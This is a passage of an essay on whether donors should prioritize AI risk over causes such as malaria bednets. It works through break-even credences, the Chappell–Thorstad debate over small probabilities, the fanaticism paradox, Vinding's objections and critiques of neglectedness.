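In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Chappell (2025) turns this reasoning into a general rule. Someone who is 99% sure that little is at stake has not shown that the expected stakes are low, because the remaining 1% may account for nearly all of the expected value.

Suppose a donor gives 99% credence to a model on which AI work is worthless, and 1% to a model on which her next dollar does 1,000 times as much good on AI as on the best alternative. Her dollar then does ten times as much expected good on AI as on the alternative. If strong new evidence raises her credence in the first model to 99.5%, it still does five times as much. The expected good would be equal if her credence in the first model reached 99.9%.

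A small credence can also have a large effect on the expected number of future people. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. They point out that a 50% chance of there being no future people only halves the expected number. But suppose someone expects 10 billion people per century for a million years. If she then gives 1% credence to a future with a trillion people per century for 100 million years, her expected number rises about a hundredfold.

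Many people find it fanatical to let tiny probabilities of huge payoffs decide what to do. Chappell agrees that a person may give a claim a vanishingly small credence if she sincerely thinks it deserves one. He does this himself with Pascal's mugger, a stranger who promises an astronomical reward in exchange for a wallet, but he thinks the scenarios behind concern for the long-term future are far more credible. Gloor answers the same charge by noting that neither smarter-than-human AI nor space settlement requires new physics, so it would be a great surprise if either turned out to be impossible. David Thorstad objects that the claims behind the high stakes are implausible or lack evidence. Chappell answers that a non-negligible credence in them is enough, a move Thorstad calls the "nontrivial probability gambit" in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*.

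Chappell's rule is limited as a guide to ranking causes because a chance of great harm can cancel an equal chance of great benefit. If a dollar spent on AI safety is as likely to hasten a catastrophe as to prevent one, high stakes are no reason to spend it.

The other is that the rule also applies to AI's rivals. Chappell uses it to defend economic growth as a way of improving the far future, though many people doubt that growth can continue for long enough. He also takes seriously some economic models in which saving lives and adding capital permanently enlarge the population. In reply to a reader, he explains that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, but that other high stakes might still outweigh them. If promoting growth also had a 1% chance of doing 1,000 times as much good as bednets, it would tie with AI in the example above. So the rule can put AI on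 a shortlist of causes with enormous expected stakes, but to rank it first, a donor still has to compare how tractable and neglected those causes are.

### The argument put to governments

In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Knight Lee, its only listed signatory, addresses policymakers instead of donors and demands that governments fund AI alignment in line with their beliefs about the risk. The United States spends about $800 billion a year on its military. Lee compares this with about $0.1 billion for AI safety, roughly a low estimate of worldwide spending, and concludes that a government that spends 8,000 times less on AI safety must believe the risk is 8,000 times smaller.

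Lee assumes that the military risk to a powerful country is at most an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. Dividing that 8% by 8,000 gives a 0.001% chance of an equally deadly AI catastrophe. The surveys Lee cites give medians of 5–12% for AI experts, about 2% for skilled forecasters and 5% for the public.

According to the letter, a policymaker can consistently put the risk below 0.001% only if she is more than 99.95% sure that studying the question properly would not bring her to agree with the experts that it is at least 2%. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.05% chance that it would. Her estimate today must then be at least 0.05% × 2%, or 0.001%, because a person's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later.

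The argument is weakest where it links risk to budget. Under logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does equal good on two equally tractable problems when their budgets are proportional to their importance. Lee needs the two problems to be equally tractable, and says in a footnote that a given percentage increase in spending should reduce both risks by similar percentages. Readers objected that governments know how to buy military strength but not AI safety. One added that more spending might simply speed up AI development, and that armies serve political purposes besides reducing risk.

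Lee replies that uncertainty about tractability can't justify so large a gap. If there is a 50% chance that spending 10% more on AI safety would cut the risk by 10%, the expected cut is at least 5%. A gap of 8,000 would make sense only if a government were almost certain that money can't help. This is a good argument for spending more than $0.1 billion, but a poor guide to how much more. By the same reasoning, a 5% risk would call for a budget of $500 billion, and a field with a few thousand workers could not use nearly that much well.

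### Counting only people alive today

Gloor and Chappell both rely on the far future to make the stakes large. A donor who doubts that future generations matter so much, or who has no way to compare value across moral views, will want to know whether AI still comes first without counting future generations.

Greaves and MacAskill compare a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near future with a lower limit on what it can do for the far future. For the near future they use bednets, which saved a life for about $4,000 according to GiveWell's 2020 estimate. They require little of AI work. In an example from the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, spending $1 billion on it gives a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That would be the chance if, for instance, AI had a 0.1% probability of causing a catastrophe and the money removed 1% of that risk.

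These odds are easily good enough if future people are counted. In the smallest of the six futures that Greaves and MacAskill list, humanity stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species, and there are 100 trillion lives. A 1-in-100,000 chance of saving them would save a billion lives in expectation, at a cost of $1 each, compared with $4,000 per life for bednets.

Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, $1 billion saves 80,000 expected lives, at $12,500 each. That is about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. More recent estimates for the best malaria charities range from roughly $3,000 to $5,000 per life, and bednets save more lives per dollar at any figure in that range. A donor who counts only present people and accepts the 1-in-100,000 odds should therefore rank malaria above AI.

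She wouldn't have to become much more worried to change her mind. AI work is as cost-effective as bednets, which save a life for $4,000, if $1 billion buys a 1-in-32,000 chance of saving everyone. The table below varies the risk while still assuming that $1 billion removes 1% of it. The middle two risk figures are the 2022 tournament's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, as reported by 80,000 Hours.

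| Risk from AI | Source of the figure | Expected present lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Illustration above | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.38% | Skilled forecasters | 304,000 | about $3,300 |
| 3% | AI experts | 2.4 million | about $420 |
| 10% | Hilton | 8 million | $125 |

On these assumptions, the break-even risk is about 0.3%. Even the skilled forecasters, who were much less worried than the AI experts, gave an estimate just above that. The last row somewhat overstates the case for AI, because Hilton's 10% includes outcomes in which humanity loses control of its future but people survive.

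The assumption about tractability matters as much as the risk, and the evidence for it is much thinner. If $1 billion removes only 0.1% of the risk, every cost in the table is ten times higher, and AI work at a 3% risk is about as cost-effective as bednets. Informal estimates among effective altruists differ even more. One is that cutting extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point would cost $100 billion, or $12,500 per present life saved. Another is that the next $10 billion would cut the risk by a full percentage point, at $125 per life, with much smaller reductions from later spending. People who agree about the risk could therefore disagree a hundredfold about the cost of saving a life.

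Counting lives rather than years of life also favours AI work over bednets, which mostly save young children. If a child saved by a net lives another 60 years, while preventing a catastrophe some decades from now gives the average person alive today another 20, each life saved from AI adds a third as many years. The break-even risk then rises to about 0.9%, well above the skilled forecasters' estimate but still below the experts'.

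Bednets may not be the best alternative for this donor either. *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* gives a rough estimate of the cost of saving a life by preventing nuclear war. It assumes a 40% chance of nuclear war within a century, 5 billion deaths if the war is total, and a 1% reduction in the risk for $25 billion. That comes to $1,250 per life, a third of the cost with bednets. The $25 billion is a guess borrowed from work on biological risks, so the estimate is weak. If it is right, though, the risk from AI must be above 1% for AI to rank first, given the table's assumption about tractability.

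AI work is easier to justify as government spending than as a donation. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), William MacAskill notes that the US government values preventing one death at around $10 million, based on what Americans would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. At that rate, the country should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of everyone in it dying. Even at the 1-in-100,000 odds, and counting only some 330 million Americans, $1 billion saves 3,300 expected lives at about $300,000 each, far below $10 million. So AI work can be an excellent use of public money for the present generation's sake and still rank below bednets for a donor.

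The argument that tiny odds are enough therefore depends heavily on the far future. Someone who counts only present people needs to believe that the risk is around 1% and that money can reduce it at a reasonable price. Many people would call that a modest credence too, but evidence could overturn it.

### Whether AI makes other causes worth less

The argument so far treats the value of the alternative as fixed, whatever happens with AI. Some people argue that AI also lowers the value of working on anything else. If AI goes well, it may cure malaria and replace factory farms without help from today's charities. If it goes badly, everyone may die and the charities' achievements would be lost. Even if its effects are just huge and unpredictable, today's plans may soon be obsolete. On this view, a higher credence in transformative AI both raises the expected value of AI work and lowers that of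 the alternatives.

The break-even formula can include this effect. Let p be her credence that AI will transform the world and that AI work is valuable for that reason. Let c be the share of the alternative's usual value that remains if this happens. The next dollar spent on AI does p × H units of expected good, and the next dollar spent on the alternative does 1 − p × (1 − c), so the break-even credence is 1 ÷ (H + 1 − c).

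| Good done by AI work if AI transforms the world (H) | Alternative keeps all its value | Alternative keeps 30% | Alternative keeps nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 37% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99% | 0.99% |

The effect on the threshold is small when H is large. Someone with a 10% credence in transformative AI can discount the alternative's value by at most 10%, because malaria charities do just as much good in the other 90% of cases. The argument makes a big difference only to people who are already confident, so it adds little for the doubters whom the 1% argument is meant to persuade. With a credence of 90% and H at 10, AI work looks nine times as good as an alternative that keeps its value if transformative AI arrives, and ninety times as good as one that loses it all.

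There are also good reasons to think other causes would keep much of their value. Many of them do their good quickly. A bednet does so within two or three years, so a donor has little reason to stop buying nets unless she expects AI to transform the world almost at once. Progress also depends on more than intelligence. A cheap way to grow meat in a factory would still need investors, new plants, legal approval and customers who want to eat it. Meat companies would have AI as well, and could use it to make factory farming cheaper. An AI that faithfully did what most people want might help those companies, since most people buy factory-farmed meat.

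The prospect of catastrophe doesn't make other work pointless either. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% should expect that work to keep its value in the other 90% of cases. Few people think the danger of nuclear war is a reason to stop treating malaria. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. Anyone who gave up on all other causes because of his forecast would have made a serious mistake.

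AI could even make some causes more valuable. Restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons does limited good while few people know how to make the weapons, but it would do much more if AI spread that knowledge. This would put c above one in the formula and raise the break-even credence, though only to 11% if H is 10 and the alternative doubles in value. Unpredictability can also count against AI work, because a transition that makes today's malaria plans obsolete may also make today's AI safety plans obsolete.

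These replies refute the claim that AI makes other causes useless. But they barely weaken the main argument for prioritizing AI, as its defenders have pointed out, because bednets could keep all their value and still do less good per dollar than AI work.

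## The view that the credence has to be earned first

The argument for a modest credence is that a doubter need only grant the case for AI some small chance of being right, because the stakes are large enough to make AI the top cause even then. In a December 2025 essay on his blog, Reflective Altruism, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that she shouldn't grant even that small chance without good evidence.

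Thorstad criticizes longtermism, the view that the far future matters most in deciding what to do today. Longtermists rely on some large claims, for instance that AI poses a significant risk of extinction soon and that people can reduce that risk. One reply to doubts about these claims, the nontrivial probability gambit, is that even a 1% chance of their being true is enough. Thorstad objects that this reply uses a made-up number in place of an argument.

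### Why so much depends on the time of perils

Thorstad's main example is the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that the risk of human extinction is high now and will soon fall very low and stay there. If it is false, preventing extinction this century may achieve little, because another catastrophe is likely to follow.

If the risk is 20% in every century, preventing a catastrophe now gives humanity the rest of this century, an 80% chance of surviving the next, a 64% chance of surviving the one after that, and so on. This adds up to five centuries on average. At 10 billion lives per century, that is 50 billion lives, only a two-thousandth of the 100 trillion in the smallest future that Greaves and MacAskill list.

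A higher estimate of extinction risk doesn't strengthen the case for reducing it if the risk stays the same every century. At a constant 1% per century, preventing a catastrophe gains 100 centuries on average, but there is only a 1% chance of a catastrophe to prevent, so removing all of this century's risk is worth one century in expectation. It is also worth one century at a constant 20%, which gives a 20% chance of gaining five centuries on average. The far future dominates the calculation only if the risk falls. If it fell from 20% this century to 0.002% in every later one, preventing a catastrophe now would gain about five million years on average.

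Thorstad finds four claims inside the versions of the hypothesis that produce very high values:

- existential risk is startlingly high now, for example 10–20% this century;
- it will fall quickly and dramatically within a few centuries;
- the risk per century will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000;
- it will then stay low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years.

Longtermists usually add that the population will grow enormously, that people will live very well, and that the long future is unlikely to go badly.

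### Why naming a possible future is not enough

Thorstad begins by pointing out that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes. Pascal's wager, for example, is the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs what they give up by believing. Critics have long replied that there might instead be a god who sends believers to hell and sinners to heaven. Naming more possible gods can't settle the disagreement.

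Thorstad adds two invented scenarios. In the "time of carols", everyone in the future spends eternity tied up and listening to Christmas carols. In the "time of Carol", a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. The sensible answer to both is that they are wildly implausible, and it would be silly to respond instead by imagining a kindly ruler named Darryl who cancels Carol out. Thorstad wants longtermists to defend the time of perils hypothesis in the same way, by arguing that it is more plausible than its rivals.

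The comparison shows that being able to describe a valuable future doesn't make it probable, but it doesn't show that the time of perils hypothesis is as improbable as the endless carols. Most people want humanity to survive and some will work to make it safer, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. This is an argument of the kind Thorstad asks for. It gives some reason to expect the risk to fall, but much less reason to expect it to fall ten-thousandfold and never rise again.

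Thorstad then argues that most strong claims about the far future must have very low probabilities. The probabilities of a thousand detailed, mutually incompatible stories can't add up to more than 100%, so they average at most 0.1%. He would readily give the time of carols a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He sees no obvious reason to put the joint probability of the four claims near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵. He thinks such claims should get a trivial probability by default, until somebody argues otherwise.

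This is correct for detailed stories, but a broad claim can cover many of them. For example, the claim that extinction risk will eventually become very low would be true if people settled other planets, governments became much better at cooperating, or safe AI protected everyone. Thorstad's default therefore applies most strongly to the narrowly described futures that yield the largest numbers.

### Four claims at 10% each

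Suppose a donor gives each of the four claims a probability of 10%. If they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

The four claims probably aren't independent. A ten-thousandfold fall in risk is necessarily dramatic, so the second and third claims overlap. A single development could also make all four true. Perhaps powerful AI is the main danger today and, once people have made it safe, will permanently protect them from pandemics, nuclear war and everything else. AI would then be the reason risk is high now and also the reason it is low later.

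The table shows how much this possibility matters when each claim still has a 10% probability overall, but a 90% probability if the story about AI is right.

| Credence in the story about AI | Chance that all four claims are true |
|---|---|
| None, and the claims are independent | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.66% |
| 5% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 6.6% |

If the claims were always either all true or all false, the chance would be 10%, a thousand times what it would be if they were independent. Even a 1% credence in the AI story raises the result 66-fold. The donor still has to justify that 1%, since the story requires that safe AI can guard against every other threat, that nobody misuses it, and that the protection lasts for a million years. But she needs evidence for only one story about AI, rather than for four unrelated coincidences.

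Whether this changes the donor's ranking depends on the odds of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose $1 billion has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a tenth of the chance Greaves and MacAskill use. If the risk stays at 20% per century, AI work saves a life for $20,000, five times what it costs with bednets. If the time of perils hypothesis is true and 100 trillion lives follow, AI work saves a life for $10. AI work and bednets are equally cost-effective at a credence of 0.2% in the hypothesis. The donor's credence is well below this if the four claims are independent, and above it if she assigns the AI story a probability of just 1%. If she expects a safe future to last a billion years instead of a million, the break-even credence is only 0.0002%, and her credence exceeds it even if the claims are independent.

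At the odds Greaves and MacAskill use, AI work costs $2,000 per life, half as much as bednets, even if the risk never falls. So a donor who counts future people might still rank AI above malaria without believing in the time of perils, but the gap would be small enough that ordinary doubts about tractability could reverse the ranking.

The risk could also fall gradually. A reader of Chappell's essay withdrew an earlier comment after realising that the future stays enormously valuable if the risk in the Nth century is proportional to 1/N. For example, the risk might be 20% this century, 10% in the next, about 7% in the third, and 0.002% by the ten-thousandth. Humanity would then have about a 14% chance of lasting a million years. It would survive for an average of about 1,700 of those 10,000 centuries, compared with four if the risk stayed at 20%. But the risk would have to keep falling for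 as long as humanity exists.

### How many times a small credence is enough

Thorstad argues that even if a 1% credence is enough once, longtermists rely on this argument too often. Each time they ask a critic to grant a doubtful claim a 1% chance, the expected value of their favoured work falls a hundredfold. In his unpublished book *Beyond longtermism*, he calls his strategy "shedding zeroes". He doesn't expect any one objection to defeat longtermism, but thinks several together could remove all of its advantage.

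How many such concessions can be made before AI work ranks below bednets depends on how many lives are at stake. The table assumes that $1 billion buys a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and that bednets save a life for $4,000. It also assumes that the concessions are independent of each other and that AI work is worthless if any of the claims is false.

| Future lives at stake | AI's initial advantage over bednets | Concessions at 1% that AI can afford | Advantage left |
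|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion (10¹⁴) | 4,000 times | 1 | 40 times |
| 10 billion a century for a billion years (10¹⁷) | 4 million times | 3 | 4 times |
| 10⁵² | 4 × 10⁴¹ times | 20 | 40 times |

The estimate of 10⁵² future lives comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Thorstad quotes a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who gives it a 0.01% chance of being right and concludes that the expected number of future lives is still 10⁴⁸. Three days later, the same blogger argued that anyone unsure about fanaticism should mostly act like a fanatic. Thorstad allows that arguing from a small probability in this way may work once, depending on the numbers, but thinks that doing it a dozen times is unlikely to succeed.

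His warning is right for the two smaller futures. For the largest, a dozen concessions at 1% would still leave AI far ahead, but the 10⁵² figure then needs closer examination, because a donor who relies on it is resting most of the case on one very speculative estimate. The table also understates the value of AI work in one respect. Preventing a catastrophe still saves billions of lives if the time of perils hypothesis is false, so doubts about that hypothesis can't reduce the value of AI work to zero.

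Each concession matters more when a donor takes other theories of rational choice seriously. Some philosophers think people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested a threshold of around 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Greaves and MacAskill reply that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, when the risk of death is about 1 in a million. The chance they use for preventing an AI catastrophe, 1 in 100,000, is ten times higher.

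Thorstad thinks this reply works better for ordinary uncertainty than for a chain of radical claims. If the one-in-100,000 chance matters only when his four claims are all true, and the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, the combined probability is one in a billion. This is below Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds but well above Monton's. Four more concessions at 1% each would take it below Monton's too.

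Other moral theories create a similar difficulty. Many people believe they have duties to their families, to people they have made promises to, or to victims of injustice, and that these don't disappear whenever a stranger could benefit more. Greaves and MacAskill argue that such duties give way when the stakes are very high, provided that helping the far future violates no serious constraint. This argument requires AI work to be much better than the alternative, so the donor can make fewer concessions. If she thinks she should set a duty aside only for something a hundred times as valuable, the 40-fold advantage in the first row of the table is too small.

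### Chappell's reply

Chappell replied in the comments on the EA Forum's copy of the Reflective Altruism essay that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had meant to explain how expected value works, and had used 1% as an illustration for readers whose own estimates were roughly similar. He wasn't trying to persuade anyone who thinks the right probability is negligible.

Chappell also objected to how Thorstad had argued in earlier work. Thorstad had written that the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis were inconclusive and that it was probably false, as though this were enough to undermine longtermism. Chappell replied that a claim can be probably false and still account for most of the expected value. As for the carols, he had already made an exception for cases where an equally credible opposite possibility cancels the stakes. He doesn't find the carols remotely as credible as the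 time of perils.

Another commenter thought the two philosophers must disagree about whether the hypothesis deserves a very low credence, and sided with Chappell if "very low" meant below about 1 in 10,000. The commenter seems right about where they disagree. Thorstad and Chappell agree that low probability and high stakes have to be weighed together, and that some hypotheses are too implausible to matter. They disagree about how plausible this one is, and about what to assume while the evidence is poor.

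Thorstad's default of a trivial probability is hard to justify for a broad hypothesis. Someone who gives such a hypothesis a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ claims to be almost perfectly certain about the next million years. Chappell draws on a point by Toby Ord and colleagues, who noted that when an argument yields a tiny probability of catastrophe, the chance that the argument is flawed may be much larger than that probability. The same caution applies to arguments that the future can't be long. But finding a flaw in the case for 10⁻¹⁵ doesn't show that the probability is 1%, and a donor still has to work out the right number.

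### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

If a large enough payoff can offset any probability, however small, expected value leads to conclusions that almost nobody accepts. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate this with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. This looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one, for 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and the probability by 0.999. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

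Every trade multiplied the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone who maximises that number should accept them all. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for comparing uncertain prospects has to accept at least one of three unwelcome conclusions:

- **Recklessness:** for any certain good, however large, there is some finite payoff that would be better to have at any given chance, however tiny.
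- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in a payoff, however vast, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** one prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

Someone who isn't timid accepts a series of trades, each for a ticket with a slightly lower probability of a much larger payoff. These trades can continue down to any probability above zero. If betterness is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, and ranking them that way is reckless.

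Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough payoff beats any modest good that is certain. Expected value theory is reckless if the value of an outcome has no upper limit. Many utilitarians believe this about the value of adding happy lives. The theory is timid if value does have a limit, because once a payoff is close to the limit, a larger one is worth almost no extra risk.

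Timidity and recklessness both have drawbacks. A timid person may have to consider events in remote parts of space and time, which she can't affect, before deciding what to do. A reckless person prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite one. Beckstead and Thomas add that if people who are unsure which theory of value is right handle that uncertainty by maximising expected utility, any credence at all in a reckless theory makes them reckless too. Thorstad's blogger draws the same conclusion and welcomes it, but someone could just as well take it as a reason to reject that way of handling moral uncertainty.

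Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution. Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. Barrett replies in *In Defence of Moderation* that some of the arguments for fanaticism threaten only the less plausible moderate views, and that others raise problems that fanatics also face. Tarsney (2026) takes a middle position in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, arguing that a rational person may take a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but not the most sweeping forms of fanaticism or its opposite.

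### Whether a credence of 1% to 20% is tiny

A 1% credence that AI poses a great danger doesn't by itself raise the problem of fanaticism, because taking such a risk seriously is unlike trading a sure thing for the devil's last ticket. The credence is a thousand times higher than Condorcet's threshold, the strictest of the three above. A 20% credence is higher still, about the chance of picking the right one of five doors at random.

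But the probability that the danger is real differs from the probability that a donor's money will affect it. The table is again based on the assumptions that $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and that smaller gifts have proportionally smaller chances.

| What has to be true | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI is as dangerous as its advocates believe | 1% to 20% |
| $1 billion prevents an AI catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 |
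| A $10,000 donation prevents one | 1 in 10 billion |
| The donation prevents one, and a long, safe future follows (at a credence of 1%) | 1 in a trillion |

A donor who gives $10,000 to buy bednets can expect to save two or three lives. If she gives it to AI work, the money will almost certainly not affect whether there is a catastrophe. A donor who ignores chances below one in a million would therefore choose bednets, even if she were 20% sure that AI is the greater problem.

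But applying that rule to one donor at a time has an odd consequence. If 100,000 people each have $10,000 to give, they can together buy a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. They might all agree that the chance is worth their combined $1 billion, yet each would refuse to contribute. Thorstad grants that the chances look better when people consider their efforts collectively.

Humanity already has some chance of surviving and some chance of catastrophe, and the donation slightly shifts the balance. The table can obscure this by making the donation look like a lottery ticket with a tiny chance of winning a future that would otherwise not exist. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of an earlier argument by Tarsney likewise describes real choices as small differences in intermediate probabilities. Avoiding fanaticism here requires a stronger principle, under which a large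 enough certain improvement beats a sufficiently small shift in probability between any two outcomes, however good or bad. Tarsney argues that this principle conflicts with very plausible assumptions, including that for any outcome, a better one is possible.

A donor can check whether her ranking depends on fanaticism by leaving out the far future. If AI work still comes first when she counts only the 8 billion people alive today, she is relying on a small chance of saving a large but ordinary number of lives, as a government does when it prepares for a pandemic. If AI work comes first only when 10⁵² lives are at stake, its rank depends on how she resolves the trilemma.

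### Important, but perhaps not the best place to work

A donor can accept that AI may shape the whole future and still deny that she should work on it first. Magnus Vinding takes this position in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Gloor, who shares his aim of reducing suffering. Vinding allows that Gloor's AI scenarios may deserve some, or even significant, priority, but not priority over everything else.

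Vinding doubts that a single AI system will become far more capable than everyone else, take over the world and preserve its original goals. He argues that the ability to achieve goals depends on machines, energy and the work of many people, so greater cognitive ability alone would not give one system such an advantage. To show how doubts accumulate, he breaks Gloor's argument into eight steps and gives each an illustrative probability, assuming the steps before it hold.

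| Probability of each step | Probability that all eight hold |
|---|---|
| 93% to 99%, Vinding's guess at Gloor's view | 77% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 1% to 40%, closer to Vinding's own view | 0.000004% |

Someone who finds each step fairly likely can therefore still think the whole scenario unlikely. But a long chain understates the danger if an AI catastrophe could happen in other ways, such as through many competing systems instead of a single one. A low probability also doesn't decide the ranking, since even 0.4% is above the break-even credence if AI work would do more than 250 times as much good as the alternative.

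Vinding has a better answer to this than his multiplication. Most of the terrible outcomes that Gloor fears from rogue AI could also result if humans settled space with advanced tools, for instance in a race between rival powers. Vinding considers human-driven settlement much more likely. If he is right, AI is not the only cause with astronomical stakes. Suppose rogue AI has a 10% chance of settling space and humans have a 40% chance, with equal suffering at stake in each case. A donor who wants to reduce that suffering should then fund work on the human case, unless her money goes at least four times as far on AI. The size of the future, on which Gloor's argument relied heavily, doesn't affect this comparison because it is the same in both cases.

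He also thinks that altruists may do more good by improving a wide range of moderately important outcomes than by trying to influence a few extreme ones, if the moderate outcomes are likely enough and easy enough to affect. His examples are promoting concern for suffering and extending moral consideration to neglected beings, which could help whether humans or AI systems control the future. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much such efforts achieve, and a donor would need an estimate to rank them above AI work.

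Some of Vinding's doubts concern the technology of his time. He warns against reading too much into the success of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* considers newer systems, which can handle a wide range of cognitive tasks and carry out increasingly long ones. This progress weakens the case for doubting that AI will become generally capable, but it provides much less evidence about whether one system could take over, or whether altruists could stop it.

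The Center sets out the case for prioritizing AI. Governments or companies might use advanced AI to entrench harmful values, humans might lose control altogether, and people might create artificial minds that suffer. The Center then gives several reasons for doubt. AI might spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, leaving more time to respond. Commercial and strategic pressures may be too strong for a small group of altruists to redirect. AI now gets so much attention that further work on it may add less than work elsewhere.

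These doubts affect different parts of the calculation. Slow progress makes AI work less urgent, strong commercial pressures make it less tractable, and the attention AI receives makes it less neglected. Because their effects multiply, several mild doubts can together lower AI's rank a great deal.

The Center's most serious doubt is whether anyone knows what to do. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably could also make them more useful to people with bad aims, and proposals to slow development also raise difficult questions. High stakes can't make up for this doubt, so a donor has to find work that she can judge to be helpful or harmful.

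The Center suggests taking AI seriously without letting it dominate, and favours work that would stay useful however the technology develops, such as building a field of AI governance concerned with suffering. It also recommends research on artificial suffering, on cooperation between AI systems and on preventing the worst outcomes, because it considers these areas highly neglected. So a donor who thinks AI as a whole is too crowded or too hard to influence might still find part of it worth her next dollar.

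## The view that neglectedness is a poor guide to where help does most

The break-even calculations so far mostly assume logarithmic returns, so the next dollar does a tenth as much good in a cause that has ten times the money. Some effective altruists think this assumption gives neglectedness far too much weight. A few would drop neglectedness altogether, while others would rely on it only until they know more about a cause.

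*Against neglectedness*, an essay published in or before June 2018, argues for dropping neglectedness as a guide. Its author thought climate change might be much more pressing than effective altruists believed, and kept meeting people who dismissed it because it wasn't very neglected. 80,000 Hours had listed the US government's spending of about $8 billion a year on climate change as one of the main arguments against working on the problem. But a large budget is a reason to stay away only if it already covers the best work. A commenter on the essay pointed out that, for all anyone knew, climate work could use $10 billion before returns began to fall.

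### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is undefined for a cause that nobody works on, because its neglectedness would be one divided by zero. Tractability is undefined too, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. 80,000 Hours avoids the problem by assuming that at least $1 million goes to every cause unless a thorough search shows otherwise. A reader of the essay added that the formula is meant for contributions that are small compared with existing resources, as most donors' are.

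Neglectedness also depends on where people draw the lines between causes. A donor could count helping one villager, whom no charity has reached, as a cause of its own. That cause would be completely neglected, even though a dollar would do no more good for her than for her neighbours.

The essay also objects that the formula's middle terms cancel. Multiplying the three ratios gives good done per dollar, but so would multiplying and dividing by any unrelated quantity. The reader replied that breaking up a quantity is useful when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. It is easier to look up roughly what a field spends than to estimate what the next dollar will achieve. This is a good defence of counting resources, but it is less helpful for AI, where most of the uncertainty is about tractability. Someone who has to guess how much risk a doubling of resources would remove is guessing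 most of what she wanted to know.

The total budget can also include work that achieves nothing. Some climate activists campaign for nuclear power and others against it. If their efforts cancelled out exactly, the formula would still count both, which would make climate change look more crowded. The same could happen with AI risk, since people in the field disagree about which work makes AI safer.

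Another commenter found an error in how the formula handles contributions smaller than a doubling. In the commenter's example, each person in a poor village already receives $2,000. The next $1,000 would add 3 units of welfare, and the $1,000 after that would add 2. Doubling the transfers therefore adds 5 units, and under the formula the first extra $1,000 counts as half of that, or 2.5 units, instead of 3. The error is small here, and it cancels out when a donor compares two causes whose returns fall at the same rate, but it can distort the comparison when the rates differ.

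### Estimating the next dollar directly

A more moderate criticism is that neglectedness is unnecessary whenever a donor can estimate directly what her money would achieve. Oehlsen compares treating malaria in sub-Saharan Africa with treating childhood cancer in the United States. In 2019, malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while cancers and other tumours killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries. Giving a child preventive malaria drugs for a season costs between $5 and $6.50. A donor can see from such figures that an extra dollar will probably save more lives against malaria, without knowing what the world spends on either disease.

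GiveWell similarly asks how strong the evidence for a programme is, how much the programme costs per life saved, and whether the charity could use more money well. It calls this last criterion "room for more funding", which differs from neglectedness because a good charity in a crowded field may still be short of money.

The comparison between AI and bednets based on Greaves and MacAskill's figures is also direct. It assumes that $1 billion buys a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and it doesn't use the size of the field. A donor who accepts that assumption can ignore neglectedness. But nobody has measured that chance, whereas GiveWell can draw on trials and delivery costs for bednets. Oehlsen recommends the three factors for cases like this. The criticism is therefore stronger for malaria than for AI, where a donor might reasonably try both methods and look for the reason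 if the results differ.

### A more general break-even credence

A donor can also give neglectedness less weight without dropping it. Suppose the value of the next dollar falls in proportion to a cause's resources raised to some power, η (the Greek letter eta). The break-even credence is then

p = (V₀ × k₀) ÷ (V₁ × k₁) × (R₁ ÷ R₀)^η

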